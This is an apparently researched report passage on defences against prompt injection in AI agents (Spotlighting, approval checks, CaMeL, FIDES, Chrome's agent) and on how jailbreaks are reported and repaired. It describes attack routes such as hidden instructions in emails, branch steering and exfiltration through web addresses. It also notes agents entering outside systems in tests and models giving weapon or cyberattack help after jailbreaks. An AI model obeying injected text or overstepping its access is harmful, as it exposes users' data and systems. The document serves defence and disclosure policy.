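Spotlighting, which Microsoft introduced in 2024, is one of the least resource-intensive measures. The application changes outside text before the model reads it, and the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the changed text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three versions in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. One puts a marker at each end of the document, one replaces every space with a special character, and one encodes the whole document in a form that a capable model can read.

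The tests used older OpenAI models and 1,000 documents, each with a hidden instruction to reply with a particular word. Without protection, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded more than half the time. Markers at the ends of each document roughly halved the attack success rate, special characters reduced it to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and encoding reduced it to zero. The special characters did not harm the model's performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform noticeably worse, though GPT-4 still performed well.

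All the attacks in this test were variations on one simple instruction, and Spotlighting later failed against adaptive attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests why it failed. In Google's experiments, the marks made the model less likely to treat trigger phrases as commands, mainly by breaking up their tokens rather than by teaching the model to track who wrote each part of the text.

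A developer can also use a classifier to look for hidden instructions. OpenAI argues that such classifiers usually miss well-developed attacks, which increasingly resemble the lies fraudsters tell people. The classifier would have to determine whether an email's claims are true, often without any information about the sender. In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that worked in half of the tests.

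### Approval by habit

Many products ask the user for approval before an agent does something risky. This should stop an attack even when the model is completely fooled, if the user reads the request. But people who see many requests stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 testers, each of whom saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Of these, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

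Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so adding human review would have added little. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the check. But to match the check, real developers would have to refuse commands more than six times as often as the testers did.

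In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the check on. Only about 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models' own resistance. A similar check in OpenAI's Codex had a larger effect, cutting the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

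User approval may work better when requests are rarer and easier to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual actions, although they may reject a plan simply because they want something different.

### Least privilege and the Rule of Two

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises mail, for example, does not need permission to send it. Windows gives its experimental agents separate accounts to limit their permissions in the same way. If an assistant lacks a permission, every attack that needs it fails, no matter how persuasive the hidden instruction is. However, a general assistant needs many permissions, an attacker can misuse any it has, and somebody has to configure each new ability.

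A program can also narrow the permissions for each task. Progent, a research tool, checks every tool request against rules that a language model writes for the task. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on a small open model. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time, but the researchers, who work for a security vendor, warn that this attack may have been weak. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

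Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's three conditions for data theft into a design rule. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also includes actions such as deleting files. An email assistant normally has all three properties. To follow the rule, its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, keep private data away from it, or have a person check each message to a new recipient. An agent may also change properties during a session, for example by researching a subject on the web and then permanently losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

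A developer can apply this rule before launch, without estimating how often attacks will succeed. But deciding what to trust is difficult, because a criminal may be writing from a friend's email account. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, that the rule does not stop false answers, and that it works poorly for background tasks because nobody supervises them.

### Blocking routes out

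Even if an attacker has already manipulated the model, the application can still stop stolen data from leaving. Microsoft (2025) lists blocking known exfiltration methods among its defences. This can miss methods that are not yet known, as ReLeak's new routes out of Copilot showed.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a more general rule for web addresses, which can carry stolen data. ChatGPT opens an address automatically only if an independent crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing the tenant's bank details would not be in the crawler's index. A list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may forward the request elsewhere, as a Microsoft Teams service did in EchoLeak.

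If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning. This can interrupt users over harmless pages that the crawler missed, and the warning again relies on the user's attention. The rule covers only data carried in web addresses and does not make the pages trustworthy.

### Design patterns for agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose the stricter principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so their six patterns restrict what an agent can do.

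| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Which listed action it chooses, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
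| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another, without tools, reads outside text | The information that the second model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program that calls tools and other models | The data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The action chosen before the removal |

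Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern in 2023. It keeps instructions in a hostile email from reaching the model that can use tools, but the email can still supply false information, such as the wrong address for a payment.

### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning, 2025) combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns with rules about where data may go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools. A quarantined model with no tools extracts information from untrusted text. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its sources and the people who may read it.

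Suppose the tenant asks the assistant to find the new letting agent's address in the landlord's latest email and send the agent the signed lease.

1. The planner reads only the tenant's request. It writes a plan to fetch the email, have the quarantined model find the address, fetch the lease and send it to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores this in a variable, a named container whose contents the planner never sees. The address keeps the untrusted label because it came from the email.
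4. The interpreter fetches the lease, whose label might allow only the tenant and the landlord to read it.
5. Before sending the lease, the interpreter checks the address and the file against its rules. The letting agent is not a permitted reader, so it blocks the message or asks the tenant to approve it.

If the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the tenant's password resets, that instruction may completely fool the quarantined model. But the quarantined model cannot search or send anything, and the plan has no step for forwarding password resets. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, however the attacker words the instruction.

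The attacker can still influence the address. If the quarantined model returns the fraudster's address, the plan continues with it, and only the rules protect the lease. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical study of agents, works through a similar example in which an address taken from an email is still marked as untrusted when the rules check it. A correct rule therefore always distinguishes it from an address that the user typed. But a lax rule would still allow the lease to be sent, and a strict one would require the tenant to approve every address found in an email, so the tenant would again start approving requests out of habit.

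### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

On the AgentDojo benchmark, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence, found CaMeL significantly slower than filters or extra instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

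Xu and colleagues point out that the guarantee also depends on correctly written rules, and that CaMeL trusts the user's request. It would therefore trust any text that the user pastes into the request from elsewhere. Data can also leak indirectly through the program's behaviour, and transfers that the rules allow separately may be harmful together. CaMeL does not try to prevent false summaries.

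A design in which the planner does not read untrusted text has the most difficulty with tasks whose steps are in that text. If a tenant asks the assistant to do whatever a landlord's letter requires, the planner cannot write the steps without reading the letter. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve each action. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in this area is determining which of these tasks can be made secure.

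CaMeL also checks its rules only when the program is about to use a tool, so it may do a lot of work before reaching a forbidden step. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole plan first. It works out the possible sequences of steps and tests them against rules. For an agent that can cut a company's computers off from the network, one rule is:

Always (computer isolated ⇒ response team has approved)

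If a sequence breaks the rule, CaMeLoT describes that sequence to the planner, which can revise the plan before any tool runs. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Information-flow rules without a fixed plan

Microsoft's FIDES uses similar labels but lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. It marks content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. A result takes the most restrictive labels of everything that went into it:

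Trust of result = lowest trust of any input

Secrecy of result = highest secrecy of any input

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports. A hidden instruction in one report causes the agent to read a file of secrets and try to post the contents in a public comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file, but the agent's context then counts as private, so the software blocks the comment even though the model has followed the hidden instruction.

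*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that FIDES, with suitable rules, stopped every injection in its benchmark. Practical attacks worked on every design tested, including FIDES, when the rules were switched off, so FIDES's labels give little protection by themselves.

The labels can also reduce approval fatigue, because the software needs to request human approval only when an action would break a rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) found that this cut requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 without lowering the share of tasks completed. Planning with the rules in mind cut requests further. On OpenAI's o4-mini, requests fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while task completion fell from 75.7% to 73.2%.

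In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, as an optional experimental feature. Its restrictions accumulate because, once the agent has read one untrusted report, FIDES treats everything else the agent does in that run as untrusted unless the developer removes the report. FIDES also treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label can leave a gap in the protection.

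### CaMeL on a desktop

CaMeL's planner must never receive untrusted content, but a desktop agent normally needs a new screenshot to choose each click, and that screenshot may contain untrusted text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried to resolve this conflict by having the planner plan ahead for many possible screens.

The plan is a program with many branches. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screen, another check tests whether the description matches what the plan specifies, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch. The planner can include a branch for closing a cookie notice in case one appears. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used.

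The researchers report that this design retained up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure is based on 109 tasks, which appear to be those that the unprotected agent had completed. The protected agent completed 62 of them when allowed five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. Repeated attempts are less useful on a real computer, where a failed attempt may already have changed a file or sent a message.

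The paper also reports a 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, but this figure seems to compare three attempts with protection to one without. On the first attempt, the protected version completed 51 of 339 tasks, while the unprotected version's published score corresponds to about 60 tasks.

Hidden text cannot add a new action to the plan, but something false on the screen can mislead the vision model and send the program down the wrong branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests it could lead the agent to a malicious website, and extra checks by other models did not reliably stop it. Rules that follow data are also harder to apply to clicks than to an action like sending an email, which always means the same thing, because a click may close a notice or delete a file depending on what is under the pointer.

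### What products use today

Some of this research is now used in a mass-market product, Chrome's agent. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks each page for injections, a rule that limits web addresses written by the model to known public ones, and Spotlighting. Google also designed the agent to use only websites relevant to the task, but started with a simpler version of this limit.

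Chrome's "User Alignment Critic", partly inspired by CaMeL, is a separate model that checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It sees only a description of the action, so text on a hostile web page cannot reach it directly. The main planner still reads web pages and uses their content to choose its next step. This lets the agent handle pages that nobody anticipated, but it means Chrome lacks CaMeL's guarantee that untrusted text cannot add a step.

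Chrome asks the user for confirmation before its agent opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. For purchases and messages, Parker wrote more cautiously that the agent "will try to pause". By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described explicit human approval as a requirement for high-stakes actions such as payments, contracts and mass emails. Approving the purchase of one T-shirt takes only a few seconds. But a company that wants an agent to pay hundreds of invoices overnight would lose most of the benefit, and an employee who has to approve them all the next morning may not read each one.

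## How flaws are reported and repaired

CaMeL and Chrome's critic are meant to limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. When an outsider finds a flaw, a lot depends on whether the company hears about it and how it responds.

Researchers and vendors argued for years before they settled on coordinated disclosure for ordinary software. The finder reports a flaw privately, the vendor repairs it, and the finder publishes the details after an agreed delay of up to a few months. Customers then learn what to install, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. Cline, for example, removed its vulnerable agent only after Adnan Khan disclosed the flaw publicly.

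If a flaw affects several vendors, someone has to tell them all and agree on a disclosure date with them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this since 1988. It receives reports, arranges repairs and publishes advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave stress that no single vendor can suppress a finding indefinitely.

The procedure still suits the conventional software around a model. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting assistants to other systems. Fixes were available for the five flaws that the firm had made public, but not yet for many of those it had reported privately. This may be because the firm publishes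 a flaw only after it is repaired. Despite the headline, the researchers did not report breaking into Anthropic's own systems.

### Why jailbreaks fit the procedure badly

Jailbreaks rarely come from a faulty line of code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shapes a machine-learning model more than a programmer's logic does, so its flaws are often hard to pin down but can be easy to exploit. A programmer can usually confirm that correcting a line of code has removed a fault, but a developer who trains a model against a jailbreak can only try more wordings and count how many still work. Microsoft's two failed repairs of the Word worm show how easily a wording can get past a repair.

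One company's repair also doesn't protect other companies' models. Shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model, SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks* reported that jailbreaks that no longer worked on ChatGPT still worked on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Old jailbreaks can also work on a new model from a company that has worked hard on its defences. According to 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines*, 11 jailbreaks already in the bounty programme's catalogue worked on Claude Fable 5 within hours of its release. 0DIN sells AI security services, and the count doesn't show how serious the 11 jailbreaks were.

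*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Each company usually takes reports of flaws through its own inbox and under its own rules, which works poorly for such jailbreaks.

### What companies accept and pay for

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI.

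The largest developers accept reports, but most treat harmful output as a content problem, separate from security flaws such as a way into another user's account.

| Company | What it treats as a security flaw | What it does about jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Conventional flaws, such as the ones for which it paid Hacktron | Its general policy excludes them. A separate bounty covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, by application and under a non-disclosure agreement |
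| Anthropic | Conventional flaws, which have their own reporting route | It has a similar bounty for the same weapons, and an open but unpaid channel for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
| Google | Conventional flaws | It excludes them from its disclosure programme and relies on feedback buttons in its products |
| Microsoft | Conventional flaws, and data theft through hidden instructions | When its own staff found Skeleton Key, it updated its assistants and told other companies |
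| xAI | Conventional flaws | It excludes them from its bounty programme and gives an email address |

The entry for Microsoft is based on its actions, as it issued CVEs for EchoLeak and ReLeak and fixed both. Prompt injection is the hardest flaw to classify as either a content problem or a security problem, because it begins with a model's bad output and can end in stolen data. A company that treats it as a content problem may leave it unfixed for a long time. xAI had still not patched the Grok leak weeks after Adversa reported it.

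Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, since a company can block one class quickly and still have the underlying weakness years later. But the time a repair might take is no reason for researchers to have nowhere to send the details. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, they got no acknowledgement and found no place to describe a method.

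xAI's email address worked no better for Barton-Cooper, who used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Only an automated reply came back.

OpenAI and Anthropic do read reports submitted to their weapons bounties, but they restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement before joining. They may say the programme exists, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Neither agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

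Keeping a jailbreak for weapons questions secret is reasonable while it still works, but much harder to justify once it doesn't. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public. Anthropic's newer channel for cyberattack jailbreaks suggests that looser terms can work. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

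Developers may also have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report. Legal scholars have warned that a developer's record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. No one has shown that any particular report went unanswered for this reason.

### The Ben-Gurion study

In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months. They developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tested, and reported it to several companies through official channels, including bounty programmes. Several never replied, and others said that such flaws were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested reporting them some other way.

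The paper does not name the companies that stayed silent or the models that failed, and it gives no success rates. *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is ‘Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning’* (Abdullahi, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the affected chatbots, but readers cannot tell which company handled the report badly.

Landymore, in *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, goes too far in taking the study as a sign that the industry was barely trying. By then, outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers at the company's invitation. The seven months are harder to excuse, because a company can read a public forum without waiting for a report. Peter Garraghan, a security researcher at Lancaster University whom Landymore quotes, argued that security takes "not just responsible disclosure, but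 responsible design and deployment practices".

### Inception and the complaint about Anthropic

In the same spring, CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. Dave Kuszmar had reported one, called Inception, and Jacob Liddle had reported the other. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight vendors' products as vulnerable to Inception, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought their reach increased the risk. It notified five of the companies on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X, for Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, 50 days after notifying the first five companies and 17 days after notifying X.

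The advisory is inconsistent about what this achieved. Its summary states that various vendors had sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. But it prints only DeepSeek's statement, and its entries for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X record that CERT/CC had received none. DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The advisory lists DeepSeek as affected by Inception in one place and as not affected in another. CERT/CC can send the same report to many companies, but it cannot make them respond.

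Kuszmar (2026) described this work for a wider audience in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, published in July, and called for slower deployment, more transparency and large-scale research into the safety of language models.

On 5 December, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported the researcher's claim that Anthropic does not answer emails from people who point out its mistakes. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks with CERT staff. Two of them had worked on Claude, and Anthropic had marked those two as resolved. A few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut in November, the researcher tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked on Claude. Anthropic is not known to have replied publicly.

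If the emails went unanswered, the reporting process failed, whether or not the flaw was fixed. Whether the repair also failed is harder to judge from one person's account, because chatbots answer partly at random and a new version can lose a protection the old one had, as an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did. Anthropic may therefore have correctly marked the jailbreak as resolved and later released a vulnerable model. In that case, developers would need to retest reported jailbreaks on each new version, as programmers routinely do with old bugs.

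The researcher argues that even the most basic blocklist would have caught the prompts. That is true, but it would have missed a reworded version, so adding one would have been a poor reason to call the flaw resolved. The complaint also links the jailbreak to incidents in which Claude agents entered outside systems. That link looks weak because the known incidents happened during tests in which no attacker was directing the models.

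### Disagreement over what counts as serious

Sometimes the people involved disagree about whether there is a flaw. In June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Claude Fable 5 and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic then cut off all public access.

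Anthropic showed the government's report to Katie Moussouris, who had built Microsoft's first bounty programme. In an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2026), she said that the experts had asked Fable to help find and patch bugs, and called the result "the model working as intended". Attackers and defenders both need to know where a program is weak, so a repair that stopped Fable from giving such help to attackers could easily have stopped it from helping the people who fix the program.

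Anthropic responded with a draft scale for the severity of cyberattack jailbreaks. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026). The scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, IT Brief New Zealand reports. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of tasks it helps with, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily others could discover it. This suits jailbreaks better than CVSS, which rates damage to the flawed system.

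Even with a common scale, there is still the question of who should do the grading. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside attacks, so they have a reason to grade successful ones leniently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from this, but researchers who disagree with a grade currently have little recourse.

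### Proposals for a shared system

The British government has tried to adapt the existing procedure. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, prepared with the National Cyber Security Centre, explored how far methods from cybersecurity could help. Professional Security reports that the two bodies drew up principles for two kinds of "safeguard bypass" programme, bounty and disclosure, drawing on the Centre's guidance for ordinary software and the Institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. They also warned that unprepared companies might mishandle the reports they receive.

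Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports the hope that such programmes will keep safeguards effective after a model's release. The term "safeguard bypass" also helps, because a company can accept a report of one without first deciding whether a jailbreak is a security flaw.

These programmes would still belong to individual companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited delay for repairs, it would help the finder publish and would pay them a bounty from a fund that the developers pay into. It would also publish how long each company took. Part of this already exists: in July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI,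 a free tool that sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process.

A clearing house would spare researchers from approaching eight companies one by one, and publishing repair times would put some pressure on slow companies. But companies would have to choose to take part, and the missing statements on Inception suggest that some may not. The clearing house would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which spies and criminals would want to steal. And it could do little about open-weight models, since delaying publication does not help anyone repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

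### How much to publish

Researchers disagree about how much detail to make public. Without detail, outsiders have to trust whoever found the flaw. Nobody can check the Ben-Gurion jailbreak from the paper, or compare 0DIN's 11 with anyone else's. Detail also lets other developers test their own models and train filters, and a public demonstration is harder for a vendor to dismiss than a private email. Secrecy also does not stop attackers who already have the method. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes people who hoard new jailbreaks so that they can use them before companies fix the flaws.

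A jailbreak is unusually easy to reuse. An attacker who reads about a software flaw often has to write a program to exploit it, but anyone can paste a jailbreak into a chat window. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking. In the Cline incident, the attacker apparently took the injection from Khan's own visible test.

Researchers usually compromise by describing the kind of attack and its effects but withholding whatever would let a reader repeat it, commonly the full prompts, the harmful parts of the answers and working code. Cato did not release its complete password stealer, for example, and FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks private. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose similar terms for non-disclosure agreements, which would keep prompts and harmful outputs secret permanently but let researchers describe their work in general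 terms after a repair or a fixed delay.

Researchers can safely publish much of what outsiders need to know, including which versions failed, in how many attempts, when the company heard about it and what it replied. The Ben-Gurion paper could have included most of this without helping an attacker much. Researchers could send the prompts themselves to a body such as CERT/CC or AISI, which could confirm that an attack works and retest them after the company reports a repair.
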